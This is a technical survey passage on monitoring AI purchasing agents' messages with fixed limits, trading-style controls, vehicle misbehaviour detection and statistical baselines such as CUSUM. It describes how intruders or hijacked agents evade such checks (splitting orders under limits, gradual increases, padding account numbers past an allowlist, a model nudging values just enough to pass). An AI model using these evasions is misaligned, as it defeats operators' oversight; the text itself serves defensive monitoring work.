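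Some products outside these frameworks now define part of an agent's normal behaviour. Microsoft's Entra builds a baseline of each agent's sign-ins and access to resources, and flags an agent that signs in more often than usual or tries to reach something it does not usually use. However, Entra assigns any risky activity to the user when an agent acts with that user's permissions, and it does not examine the content of messages. AWS advises operators to build baselines from measures such as which tools an agent chooses and how often it escalates a case. An operator who wants a baseline of quantities and prices will probably still have to build it.

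### Are agents more predictable than people?

*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (Huang, Mehmood and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents are more predictable than people in some respects because they follow programmed objectives and constraints. It proposes a "behavioural fingerprint" for each agent, a list of numbers describing its decisions, interaction style, resource use and timing. The distance between the current list and the baseline measures how far the agent has departed from normal.

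Their argument is strongest for agents with a narrow job. A buying agent that runs on fixed rules doesn't vary its behaviour, hours or location as a person does, so contact with a stranger is a much stronger sign of an anomaly for the agent than for a sales manager. The steady tool sequences that Yagubyan measured suggest that language-model agents have some of the same regularity.

An agent's behaviour can change more suddenly than a person's. A new model or an edited prompt can change all of an agent's habits at once, and a hostile instruction in a document can redirect it between one message and the next. Mehta's agents varied even when nothing had changed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that agents make more sophisticated evasion possible. An intruder who controls an agent can make it reproduce its old timing and quantities exactly, which would be difficult for someone impersonating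 a colleague.

Neither Huang and colleagues nor Yagubyan compared agents with people on the same tasks, so we don't know whether agents behave more regularly than people. The answer probably depends on the agent. If an agent follows fixed rules or does one well-defined task, the structured fields in its messages should be more regular than a person's. There is much less reason to expect this of a general-purpose agent that runs on a language model. An operator can test how regular an agent is by sending it the same request 30 times and checking which fields change.

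## Range, format and consistency checks on numbers

Some orders are wrong regardless of the buying agent's history, such as one with a quantity of −50 or a total that differs from quantity times price. Fixed rules can find these errors without an order history, so they are especially useful for new agents.

### Six checks on one order

The supplier in the running example might use these rules, in this order:

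| Check | Rule | Order that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Type and format | Quantity is a whole number | 100.5 cartridges |
| Unit | Cartridges come singly or in boxes of ten | 100 kg of cartridges |
| Hard limit | Quantity is from 1 to 500 | 1,000 cartridges |
| Rate of change | Quantity is between half and double the last order for that item | 250 cartridges after an order for 100 |
| Agreement between fields | Total equals quantity times price | 100 gaskets at $2.00, total $2,000 |
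| Agreement with an outside source | Price matches the supplier's catalogue | 100 cartridges at $0.40, total $40.00 |

The format check comes first because the other checks need a valid number. The way a programmer writes a range rule can determine whether it catches NaN ("not a number"), a special value in many programming languages that results from calculations such as zero divided by zero. NaN is neither greater nor less than any number, so it passes a rule that rejects quantities above 500 but fails one that accepts only quantities from 1 to 500.

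The unit check rejects units that do not fit the item and converts quantities in other units to single cartridges. If the unit is missing, the program should request it, because a guess could be wrong by a factor of ten. The hard limits catch some of the remaining unit errors. Suppose every genuine order is for 80 to 320 cartridges. A tenfold error would change that range to either 800 to 3,200 or 8 to 32. Limits of 1 and 500 would stop all the inflated orders but none of the reduced ones. Raising the lower limit to 33 would stop those too, provided the agent never needs to order fewer than 33 cartridges.

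The rate-of-change check compares each order with the one before, so it can flag a legitimate jump twice. If the agent usually orders 100 cartridges but orders 300 to restock, the check flags that order for being triple the previous one, then flags the next order for 100 because it is only a third of the restocking order. The check also misses gradual changes. An intruder who raises each order by 20% reaches 430 cartridges after eight increases without breaking this rule or the hard limit. Also comparing each order with one from a month earlier would help detect such increases.

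The order for 100 gaskets has an ordinary quantity and unit price, but it gives the total as $2,000, and 100 × $2.00 is $200. This check can't identify which field is wrong. The total may have an extra zero, or the agent may have meant 1,000 gaskets or a price of $20.00. The supplier should therefore ask the agent instead of correcting the order itself. The rule also needs some tolerance, because rounding the unit price to the nearest cent can change the total by up to half a cent per unit, or $0.50 for 100 units. Tax and delivery charges need their own fields, or every order that includes them will fail the check.

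An intruder who controls all the fields in a message can make them agree. For example, an order for 100 cartridges at $0.40 each has a correct total of $40.00, and only a comparison with the catalogue shows that the price should be $4.00. This comparison works because the buying agent cannot edit the catalogue. If the catalogue is out of date, the comparison will flag honest orders at the new price.

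If an order fails the format check, there is little point in running the others. If it passes, all the remaining checks are worth running, because the combination of failures can suggest a cause. An order for 1,000 cartridges with a total of $4,000 breaks only the quantity rules, so the agent probably did ask for 1,000. If the total is $400, it also doesn't match the quantity, which is probably a unit error.

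An order for 130 cartridges at $4.00 each, totaling $520.00, passes all six checks, even though the quantity is three standard deviations above the agent's average of 100. Hard limits narrow enough to reject this order would amount to a crude baseline, and they would also reject the restocking orders.

### Where limits come from

A limit can come from physics, law, a contract, a budget or past data. Messages between vehicles are a good example. Connected cars broadcast their position, speed and acceleration several times a second so that other cars can avoid collisions. The senders are on-board computers, not language models. They sign their messages, but a broken sensor or an attack can still make the numbers false.

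In *Physics-Based Misbehavior Detection System for V2X Communications*, Andrade Salazar, McDaniel and colleagues (2022) derived a limit for almost every field in these messages. They based the maximum acceleration on the fastest passenger cars, which reach 26.83 m/s (60 mph) in about 2.65 seconds, giving 26.83 / 2.65 = 10.12 m/s². The maximum width of 2.6 metres comes from US law. They found no useful physical limit for speed, so they took the highest US speed limit, 85 mph (38 m/s), and added a margin of 4 m/s.

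The speed rule rejects any report above 42 m/s, so it wrongly rejects a speeding car that truthfully reports 100 mph (about 45 m/s). It is also too loose for most roads, where a car could report twice its real speed and stay under 42 m/s. Andrade Salazar and colleagues applied their checks to 22.5 million real messages from US field tests. The speed and acceleration limits found no errors, and the researchers suggest tightening both.

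A contract limit can be as loose as a speed limit. A budget has the advantage of limiting total spending over a period. A budget of $2,000 a day would stop the afternoon's repeated $400 orders at the sixth, even though each order is acceptable by itself.

Past extremes, which Frost and Nieße used as limits for energy agents, are easy to compute but produce a predictable number of false alarms. If the agent's orders are independent and its ordering pattern does not change, the chance that the next order is larger than all n before it is at most 1/(n + 1), and the same bound applies to the chance that it is smaller than all of them. With 250 past orders, the chance of breaking either limit is up to 2/251, or 0.8%, which is about two false alarms in the next 250 orders. Past extremes are also fragile, because one undetected bad order for 480 cartridges raises the upper limit to 480.

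Limits that are too narrow also cause harm. If ordinary order sizes roughly follow a bell curve, an upper limit of 120 would stop about 2% of ordinary orders, along with every restocking order. Staff who keep releasing good orders may start to approve every held order without checking it. They may also raise the limit to perhaps 5,000, which would end the false alarms but let through an order for 50 times the usual quantity.

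### Blocking and warning

The operator can avoid some of this by setting two limits on the same field. The supplier might block orders above 500, which the contract forbids, and only warn about orders above 330, which would be larger than any before. Blocking makes most sense when no legitimate message should break the rule or when the damage would be hard to reverse. Limits based on past behavior are better used for warnings.

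In *LAST-V2X* (2026), a language model writes test scenarios for vehicle communication, and checks on each scenario can produce errors, warnings or notes. An error blocks the scenario, and the system sends it back to the model with the fields responsible and the smallest change that would fix them. A warning lets the scenario run, and a note only records information about it. *AgentSpec* (2025), which applies to language-model agents more generally, can respond to a broken rule by stopping the agent, asking the user, triggering a preset action or making the model reconsider.

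Sending an error back to the agent helps when the agent has made a mistake. But an intruder who learns that the limit is 500 can send two orders for 499. Even without an intruder, the model may change the number just enough to pass, and in Nandula's extraction tests, retries after a failed check did not reduce the number of wrong answers that got through. It seems safer to return detailed errors for formats and units, and to send breaches of a quantity limit to a person.

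Blocking also can't enforce every kind of rule, even in principle. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) cites Schneider's 2000 proof that a monitor which can only halt a program can enforce exactly the "safety properties", rules that some bad event never happens. The supplier's check can guarantee that no order above 500 goes through, but not that a needed order arrives.

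### Controls on automated trading

Financial regulators already require checks like these. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms whose algorithms send orders to exchanges. The orders consist mainly of prices and volumes, so the parallel with the buying agent is close. Article 15 lists the controls that a firm must apply before an order reaches the market. The last column gives an invented equivalent for the buying agent.

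| Control | What it does | Equivalent for the buying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Blocks or cancels orders outside set price limits | Block cartridge prices outside $3.50 to $4.50 |
| Maximum order value | Keeps out orders of uncommonly large value | Block totals above $2,000 |
| Maximum order volume | Keeps out orders of uncommonly large size | Block quantities above 500 |
| Message limit | Prevents an excessive number of orders, changes and cancellations | Allow three messages an hour |
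| Execution throttle | Disables the system after a set number of repeated executions | Stop the agent after five orders in a day |

Once the throttle has disabled a trading system, only a designated member of staff can turn it back on. The firm must also count every order towards its limits as soon as it sends the order. If the supplier updated its daily total only once an hour, six of the buying agent's repeated orders could pass before the total changed.

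Article 15 requires firms to base their market and credit risk limits on factors such as their capital and trading strategy, how long they have traded by algorithm and how much they rely on outside vendors. Firms must also adjust these limits as prices and liquidity change. The article gives no figures for the limits.

The regulation lets a firm release a blocked order, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the release, and a designated person has to authorise it. This handles an unusual but justified order much better than raising the limit for everyone.

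A recital in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* also calls for real-time alerts about disorderly trading or breached limits, and for controls after the trade. *Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), requires trading venues to have their own price collars and maximum order values and volumes. *Pre trade controls*, from the Vienna stock exchange (Wiener Börse), describes the same checks. Checking orders at both the sender and the exchange protects against a sender whose own limits have failed or are under an intruder's control.

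These rules are good evidence of what limits a careful operator would set, but they contain no data on how many bad orders the limits stop. For detection rates, we have to use data from vehicles.

### Measured results from vehicles

The VeReMi datasets contain simulated messages between cars, some of which send false data on purpose. Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) introduced the original dataset in *VeReMi*. They ran 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg with five ways of faking a position, then tested four simple checks at several thresholds. They found that a check could work well against one attack and fail completely against another.

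The range check rejects a position too far away for the receiver to have picked up the signal. It worked well against cars that sent a fixed false position or a random one from anywhere in the area. It worked much less well against cars that added a fixed offset of about 290 metres to their true position, since the false position was often still within range. Strict thresholds also lowered its precision, because the simulated radio signal sometimes carried further than expected.

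The speed check compares a car's reported speed with the speed implied by its last two positions. It did surprisingly well against random offsets but could not detect the fixed offset, because adding the same amount to both positions leaves the distance between them unchanged. An intruder who added 30 cartridges to every order could evade a similar check, because the changes between orders would look normal after the first inflated order. The speed check also raised false alarms when cars braked for traffic lights, because their speed changed between messages.

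A check for cars that had barely moved was good at catching cars that pretended to have stopped, especially in dense traffic. Against the fixed-offset attack, its precision in dense traffic stayed at 0.3 whatever the threshold. Since 30% of the cars were attackers, that is no better than flagging messages at random. Van der Heijden and colleagues conclude that the range and speed checks complement each other and that future work should combine them.

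Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Physics Joins AI*, did this with an extended version of the dataset. Their program predicts each message from the previous one. If a car reports a speed v and an acceleration a, then after t seconds its speed should be v + at and it should have moved vt + ½at². For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s and accelerating at 1 m/s² should reach 21 m/s after one second, having moved 20.5 metres.

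The program scores the difference on a scale instead of using a single cut-off. A speed within 10% of the prediction scores 0, one that is off by 25% or more scores 1, and the score rises steadily in between. Position and the rate at which acceleration changes have similar scales. For the rate at which acceleration changes, the lower bound is based on passenger comfort and the upper bound on what a vehicle can physically do. A range check provides the fourth score. The program flags the message if the four scores add up to at least 1, so several small discrepancies can count as much as one large one.

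These rules caught 86.4% of false messages and flagged 9.5% of genuine ones. That false-positive rate is tolerable in a dataset where 30% of the cars misbehave, but if only 1% of messages were false, about 92% of the flags would be false alarms. Some of the errors come from the simulation, which sends one message a second and lets cars turn a corner almost instantly. Ghiro and colleagues expect the rules to do better with ten messages a second, the usual rate for cars that drive in close formation.

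About 10% of message pairs implied impossible movements, such as a sudden U-turn, usually because messages in between had been lost. The program marks these pairs as undecidable and lets a learned model decide. The supplier's program should treat an order similarly when it has no recent order to compare it with, because an order hasn't passed a check that could not run.

Combining the rules with the learned model worked much better than using either alone. The combination caught at least 99.7% of every kind of false message except replayed ones, and wrongly flagged almost no genuine messages. It caught 93.8% of the replays, in which a car repeats data it received earlier from another car. The numbers in a replay are consistent because they were once true. A repeated order is consistent for the same reason, so the supplier should give each order a unique number and reject duplicates.

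The range check was important because the other rules use only what the sender reports. A moving car that claims to be parked can send perfectly consistent data, but its claimed position eventually falls far enough behind the receiver to fail the range check. *Physical Layer Plausibility Checks* (2019) went further and used radio signal strength, which is harder to fake than a number in a message. Two of its three checks had much higher recall and precision than earlier checks on message content.

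Andrade Salazar and colleagues report that their system caught about 85% to 95% of the attacks they simulated on real traffic data, mostly by comparing fields the attacker had changed with fields the attacker did not control. Detection rates may be lower for newer attacks. In *VeReMi NextGen*, Hermann, Remmers and colleagues (2026) built a dataset with more realistic traffic, sensor errors and 15 kinds of attack, and found the attacks harder to detect than those in the extended VeReMi data.

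### Rules for language-model agents

According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the defences supplied with tool-using language-model agents are mostly rules. Few published tests concern numbers. The closest is a test of an allowlist, a list of approved values for a field. Rassul and Rashid (2026) ran it on the AgentDojo benchmark in *AgentShield*. Their program allowed bank transfers only to known accounts, emails only to approved domains, and web requests only to listed addresses. It ran alongside two kinds of trap, fake tools and fake passwords.

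Rassul and Rashid ran 512 attacks on each of four models, with hostile instructions hidden in the data the agents read. The allowlist fired between 105 and 127 times per model. These counts don't measure recall, because the models ignored most of the attacks, so there was often nothing to catch. With the traps included, the system caught 117 of the 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini.

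The allowlist raised no false alarms in 485 normal runs, and Rassul and Rashid calculate an upper bound of 0.79% on the false-positive rate. But the runs were 97 tasks repeated five times each, on one model. Treating the 97 tasks as the sample raises the bound to about 3.8%. A real company also takes on new suppliers, and the first payment to each will fail until somebody updates the list.

In a separate test of attacks designed to evade detection, five got through on Llama 3.3 because the model added spaces to account numbers, which broke the exact-match check. A strict allowlist should reject any value it does not contain, so presumably the program no longer recognised the text as an account number. Two more got through on DeepSeek-V3, which put stolen passwords in a field that the allowlist did not cover. The supplier can avoid both problems by standardising the format before comparing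 values and rejecting any field without a rule.

An approved value always passes this allowlist, so an agent that sends $50,000 instead of $50 to a known account breaks no rule. Rassul and Rashid leave analysis of the values themselves to future work.

A program can also learn rules from an agent's past runs. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts with expert-written rules and a set of runs that people have labeled safe or unsafe. It finds the runs that the rules get wrong, then searches for properties that separate the missed attacks from the false alarms. It uses these properties to add a condition, an exception or a new rule, and keeps the change if the results improve. For example, a rule against all network calls wrongly flags scripts that install software packages, so the program adds an exception for package managers. If the rule misses a script that steals passwords, the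 program adds a rule for scripts that read credentials and contact an outside host.

Limits can raise false alarms or miss unsafe runs, and the expert rules had both problems. For agents that run code, they caught 97% of unsafe runs, but only 54% of the runs they flagged were unsafe. For simulated household robots, they raised no false alarms but caught only 33% of unsafe runs. The learned rules reached an F1 of 0.98 for code and 0.93 for robots.

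Both results are probably higher than the rules would achieve in everyday use. Ma and colleagues generated the safe code runs with prompts designed to avoid triggering the properties the rules rely on. For the robots, the error counts imply 52 unsafe runs, the total in the dataset, so the test seems to have included runs used to improve the rules. About half of all runs were unsafe, a far higher share than an operator would normally see.

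*AutoSpec* chooses from 16 to 24 true-or-false properties that people have defined for each domain. It could learn to use the property "quantity above 500" but not that 500 is the right number. A program could learn numerical rules by proposing simple relations and keeping those that hold for every past order. This method would find "total equals quantity times price", but if the price had never changed, it would also find "price equals $4.00", and orders placed after the first price rise would violate that rule. Someone who knows the contract should therefore review learned rules before they are used to block anything.

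There is little evidence on numerical limits in language-model agents' messages. *AgentShield* tested approved values and *AutoSpec* tested true-or-false properties, but neither measured how well a limit on a quantity or price detects a bad message. The arithmetic checks should work equally well whatever kind of agent sends the order. The detection rates from vehicles are less likely to hold for language-model agents, because physics constrains a car's movements, while very little prevents a buying agent from ordering 130 cartridges one day and 90 the next.

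## Comparing messages with a statistical baseline

An order for 130 cartridges breaks none of the supplier's fixed rules, so the supplier has to compare it with what the buying agent usually orders. The supplier can do this with a statistical baseline, which takes a few lines of arithmetic and needs no examples of attacks. Anyone can check the result by hand.

### Standard and robust scores

The standard score, or z-score, is the number of standard deviations between a value and the average of past values:

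z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the baseline consists of nine recent orders: 94, 96, 98, 99, 100, 101, 103, 105 and 106. Their mean is 100.2 and their standard deviation is 4.0, so an order for 130 has a standard score of about 7.5. A common rule flags any score above 3 or below −3. If the agent's usual orders follow a bell curve whose mean and standard deviation are known exactly, this rule flags 0.27% of them, or one in 370.

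Nine orders give only rough estimates of the mean and standard deviation, so the rule flags about 2% of usual orders. High scores are also more likely to occur by chance when there are many values to check. Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) calculate in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers* that a single value from a bell curve has a 0.135% chance of being three or more standard deviations above the mean, but the largest of 40 values has a 5.3% chance.

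Bad data in the baseline causes more trouble. Suppose a parser bug adds a past order for 1,000 cartridges. The mean rises to 190.2 and the standard deviation to 284.6, so the order for 130 now scores about −0.2 and passes. The order for 1,000 scores only 2.85, so a cutoff of 3 misses it too. As Iglewicz and Hoaglin explain, an extreme value inflates the standard deviation used to judge it, so no value in a set of n can score more than (n − 1)/√n, which is 2.85 for ten values. An operator who cleaned this baseline by deleting every value that scored above 3 would therefore keep the bad order, however large it was.

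The robust score replaces the mean with the median (the middle value) and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation, or MAD:

robust score = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

The MAD is the median distance of the past values from their median, ignoring whether each value is above or below it. For the nine orders, the median is 100 and the sorted distances are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6, so the MAD is 3. The factor of 0.6745 puts the result on the same scale as a standard score, because the MAD of a bell curve is 0.6745 standard deviations. Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest flagging robust scores beyond 3.5.

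| Baseline | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | MAD | Standard score of 130 | Robust score of 130 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nine orders | 100.2 | 4.0 | 100 | 3 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Nine orders and the 1,000 | 190.2 | 284.6 | 100.5 | 3.5 | −0.2 | 5.7 |

The median and the MAD stay bounded even if up to four of the ten values are wrong by any amount, but a single bad value can shift the mean and standard deviation without limit.

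The score needs robust measures of both the center and the spread. AWS's *Using CloudWatch anomaly detection*, the manual for a monitoring service, includes a sample query that sets the upper limit at the median of the past hour plus three standard deviations. For the ten orders above, that limit would be 100.5 + 3 × 284.6, or about 954, and the order for 130 would fall well below it.

Robust scores have two drawbacks. First, the median and MAD barely reflect rare values, whether or not those values are mistakes. In the earlier example of 250 ordinary orders and 10 large orders before holidays, each large order would get a robust score of about 20. Second, the formula can divide by zero when an agent is very regular. For example, if more than half of the past orders are for exactly 100 cartridges, the MAD is zero. Setting a minimum spread, such as two cartridges, avoids this.

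### Detecting slow changes

Both scores measure each order separately, so they miss small changes that persist. Suppose the mean is 100, the standard deviation is 4, and an intruder changes every order to 104. Each order is one standard deviation above the mean, so none reaches the three-deviation limit of 112.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the small differences. It starts at zero, and each new order x updates it:

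new sum = max(0, old sum + x − mean − allowance)

The allowance is the deviation from the mean that the operator is willing to ignore in each order. It makes the sum drift back towards zero while the agent behaves normally. With a mean of 100 and an allowance of 2, each order for 104 adds 104 − 100 − 2 = 2 to the sum. If the limit is 20, ten such orders bring the sum to the limit, and the eleventh takes it to 22 and triggers a flag. A second sum, with x and the mean swapped, detects orders that are getting smaller.

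The method dates from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on industrial inspection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) places the monitoring of deployed language models in the same tradition. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, part of an online textbook, recommends an allowance of half the shift that the operator wants to detect quickly and a limit of five standard deviations. These give the allowance of 2 and the limit of 20 used here.

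Real orders would vary around 104, and some would cross the three-deviation limit by chance. The chapter calculates how many values each method needs on average before raising a flag. It includes a third method, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which averages past values but gives the most weight to recent ones.

| True average order | Three-deviation limit | CUSUM | EWMA (40% weight on newest value) |
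|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 (no change) | 370 | 465 | 370 |
| 102 | 155 | 38 | 58 |
| 104 | 44 | 10 | 13 |
| 108 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 112 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM detects the shift to 104 about four times as fast as the three-deviation limit and raises fewer false alarms. The three-deviation limit is slightly faster for large shifts, so running both makes sense.

A CUSUM can also show how far the average has moved. The estimate of the new average is the old mean, plus the allowance, plus the sum divided by the number of orders since it was last zero. Here that is 100 + 2 + 22/11 = 104. The position of the last zero also suggests when the change began, which helps an investigator look for a software update from the same day.

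One large order can keep the sum high for several orders afterwards. A justified order for 130 adds 28, and if the next orders are all for 100, the sum stays above 20 for three more orders. Once someone has approved the large order, the operator should remove its contribution from the sum.

How well this works for agents depends on how long the problem lasts. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, injected failures into the runs of language-model agents and compared two kinds of detector. One scored each step separately, while the other predicted each step from earlier ones and added up the prediction errors in a CUSUM. When the run had at most three steps left after the failure began, the CUSUM detector caught 9 percentage points more of the failures than the per-step detector. With nine or more steps left, it caught 40 points more.

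A CUSUM also needs a period of normal behavior to compare against. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three language models in 100-turn conversations that required them to track budgets, stock and similar records. Their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, too early for a detector to form a baseline from the same conversation. The baseline should therefore come from earlier conversations that someone has checked.

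Recomputing the mean from recent orders creates a further weakness, because an intruder's orders then shift the mean. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found a trade-off in simulated groups of language-model agents. Fixed baselines flagged agents that were legitimately learning, while baselines that moved with recent behaviour adapted to slow attacks and missed them. The paper shows that a CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same problem.

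### Counts, delays, errors and contacts

The same methods also work on metadata. AWS's *AGENTSEC06-BP04 Monitor and detect coordination anomalies*, part of its guidance for systems of language-model agents, recommends tracking five measures for each workflow. The examples in the table are invented.

| AWS metric | Normal for the buying agent | Possible anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Message rates between agents | Two messages a day | Six in an hour |
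| How often a workflow runs | Restocking once a quarter | Restocking three times in a week |
| Response delays | Replies in about 200 milliseconds | Replies in 280 milliseconds |
| Error rate for each pair of agents | 2% of requests to the supplier fail | 10% fail |
| Changes in who talks to whom | Supplier and warehouse only | First message to a bank's agent |

AWS advises operators to collect these measures during normal operation before they turn on any alerts. It gives no limits or detection rates, so operators can use the list to choose what to monitor but can learn little from it about how well that monitoring works.

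**Message rates.** Standard scores work poorly when counts are small. Two messages in an eight-hour day is an average of 0.25 an hour. If messages arrive independently at a steady rate, their hourly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or 0.5 here. An hour with two messages then has a standard score of (2 − 0.25)/0.5 = 3.5 and triggers a flag. But 2.6% of ordinary hours have two or more messages, so this causes a false alarm about once a week. It is better to calculate the probability directly. The chance of three or more messages in an hour is 0.2%, so a limit of three would raise a false alarm about every 58 working days. It would still catch the afternoon of repeated orders at the third order, 20 minutes after the first.

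An hourly limit can miss 20 messages spread over a day, and a daily limit reacts slowly to a burst, so operators often need both. A high count does not show that the messages are harmful. For example, a behavioural check in Gosmar and Dahl's prototype flagged legitimate repetition.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* gives an invented example in which an agent's response delay averages 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 15. The limit is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, either side of the average, so a delay of 280 milliseconds raises an alert and one of 230 does not. An unusually short delay can also matter, for example if a program returns a stored answer without doing the work.

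An error rate is hard to interpret without the number of messages it is based on. If 2% of requests normally fail, one failure in ten requests is five times the usual rate, but ten normal requests have an 18% chance of including at least one failure. Twenty failures in 500 requests is only twice the usual rate, but it is much stronger evidence of a problem because it is 3.2 standard deviations above the expected ten.

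Şenol calculated how large a drop in accuracy must be for a detector to find it reliably. The calculation assumes that 80% of answers are normally correct, that the detector averages the last 20 answers, and that it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The smallest drop it can catch 80% of the time is then 24 percentage points. Pooling six conversations lowers this to 10 points, and pooling 18 lowers it to 5, because the smallest detectable drop shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. An operator with several buying agents on the same model could pool their errors, though the pooled rate would not show which agent was making the errors.

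Ten agents have 90 possible sender-receiver pairs, most of which may never exchange a message. The operator keeps a list of pairs that have communicated and flags any new one, which requires no average. AWS also recommends comparing the map of actual contacts with the documented boundaries between agents, which can reveal a forbidden contact present since the first day. For pairs already on the list, the operator can compare each receiver's share of the messages with its usual share.

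### Several features at once

An operator who monitors quantity, price, delay, message length and so on will soon have 20 features. If each one follows a bell curve and has a 0.27% chance of crossing its three-deviation limit, and the features are independent, the chance that a normal message crosses at least one limit is

1 − 0.9973²⁰ ≈ 0.053

About 5% of normal messages would be flagged. For 1,000 normal messages a day, that is 53 false alarms, compared with about three for a single feature. Raising each limit to about 3.8 standard deviations brings the overall false alarm rate back to 0.27%, but the detector then misses a message that is 3.5 standard deviations from the mean in just one feature. Correlated features produce fewer false alarms than this calculation suggests.

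Another approach is to combine the standard scores into one distance from normal:

distance = √(z₁² + z₂² + … + z₂₀²)

This can find a message that is slightly odd in many ways. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) uses a version that also divides by the square root of the number of features, so that scores stay comparable when that number changes.

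The plain distance ignores relationships between features. Suppose the buying agent tends to order more after a longer wait, with a correlation of 0.9 between the quantity and the number of days since the last order. One order is two standard deviations above the average quantity and follows a wait two standard deviations above average. Another is equally large but follows a wait two standard deviations below average. Both have a plain distance of √8, or about 2.8, although only the second departs from the agent's usual pattern.

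The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this. For two features with correlation r, it is

distance = √[(z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)]

The first order now has a distance of 2.1 and the second 8.9. Neither would have crossed a three-deviation limit on quantity or waiting time. The correction needs more data because 20 features have 190 correlations to estimate. If the baseline has no more messages than features, the full calculation is impossible. One bad value can distort the correlations just as it distorts a standard deviation.

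Distances can also hide a single strange feature. With 20 independent features, a normal message has a plain distance of about 4.5 because many small differences add up, so a limit that flags 0.27% of normal messages has to be about 6.5. An order that is four deviations out in quantity and ordinary in the other 19 features scores about 5.9 and will usually pass, even though the separate limit of 3.8 would catch it. Dubey dealt with this by scoring each group of features separately and using the highest score. Running separate limits alongside a combined distance has a similar effect.

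Naagarajan and Streif tested distances from a baseline on 660 runs of a language-model agent that handled airline and retail customers. They built the baseline from successful runs and measured how well each score identified failed ones. The distance computed from the model's internal activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs) reached an AUROC of 0.787, but an observer who has only the messages cannot compute it. Step count reached 0.716 and transcript length reached 0.640. Both results also depended on the task. Longer transcripts indicated failure in the airline runs, with an AUROC of 0.740, but failed retail runs were slightly shorter than successful ones. A combined airline and retail baseline would obscure that difference.

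### When a simple baseline is enough

A statistical baseline is often enough for an agent that has a narrow job, behaves consistently and sends messages with a few numerical fields. It also works for failures that change how the agent acts. Dubey's main detector caught between 48% and 100% of runs in which an agent got stuck in a loop, depending on the dataset. But the baseline has to match the agent. When Dubey calibrated the detector on one language model and used it on another, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and its AUROC was 0.527, close to random guessing. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.885.

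These methods work badly when an agent's normal values fall into separate groups. If half of an agent's orders are for 50 units and half are for 150, an order for 100 gets a score of zero, the most normal score possible, although the agent has never placed one. Language-model agents produce this pattern in their timing. Lamagna, Cabellos and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Traffic Modelling of Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the gaps between calls to a language model in 500 runs of each of three arrangements of agents. In one, an agent proposed an answer and several others began reviewing it at the same time. As a result, more than half of the gaps were under 50 milliseconds, while most of the rest lasted several seconds. The average was 6.88 seconds and the median was 0.41 milliseconds. A gap of two seconds hardly ever occurred, although it is less than one standard deviation from the average.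 Separate baselines for the two kinds of gap would solve the problem.

Heavy tails, where very large values are more common than a bell curve allows, cause false alarms. When every agent messaged every other, Lamagna and colleagues found that the gaps over 50 milliseconds had a median of 0.67 seconds and roughly followed a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. Their fitted curve has a mean of 1.3 seconds and a standard deviation of 2.2 seconds, so the upper three-deviation limit is about 8 seconds. About 1.6% of normal gaps would exceed it, 12 times as many as for a bell curve. The lower limit would be negative, so no gap could be flagged as too short. Taking logarithms before computing the scores gives limits of about 0.02 and 22 seconds and brings the false alarm rate back to 0.27%.

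Daily cycles in message volume can hide an attack. Suppose a group of agents sends 60 messages an hour for half the day and 5 an hour for the other half. The overall average is 32.5 with a standard deviation of about 28, so 50 messages in a quiet hour looks ordinary. Comparing each hour with the same hour on previous days would expose the spike. AWS CloudWatch models hourly, daily and weekly patterns from up to two weeks of data, and it lets operators exclude unusual periods. A job that repeats every 37 minutes would not fit any of these patterns.

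Anomalies in the meaning of a text are the hardest to find. "Please deliver to our usual address" and "Please deliver to our new address" are almost the same length and could arrive at the same time of day. On a public set of agent runs labeled safe or unsafe, Dubey's detector caught 51% of the runs in which an agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information.

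Text embeddings do not reliably fill this gap. In Naagarajan and Streif's main test, the distance between a run's embedding and the average embedding of successful runs had an AUROC of 0.551. In an earlier test, the AUROC was 0.805, but it fell to 0.547 when a different language model played the simulated customers. A text baseline can therefore stop working when only the other party changes.

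## Training a model on one agent's messages

Suppose the buying agent starts ordering for several production lines. Every working day it orders about 100 units at 9:00, about 300 at noon and about 100 at 15:00. One morning, it orders 300 units at 9:00. The quantity and the time are each ordinary for this agent, but it has never combined them before.

A statistical baseline misses this order. Its quantity is 1.4 standard deviations above average and its hour is 1.2 below. Small orders come both before and after the large ones, so quantity and hour are uncorrelated overall, and the order's Mahalanobis distance is only 1.9, compared with about 1.4 for ordinary orders. An operator who knew about the three groups could give each one its own baseline. A trained model can find the groups in the data, which helps most when there are ten columns and nobody knows which combinations are normal.

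### Four ways to score a message

Four common kinds of model can do this without labeled anomalies.

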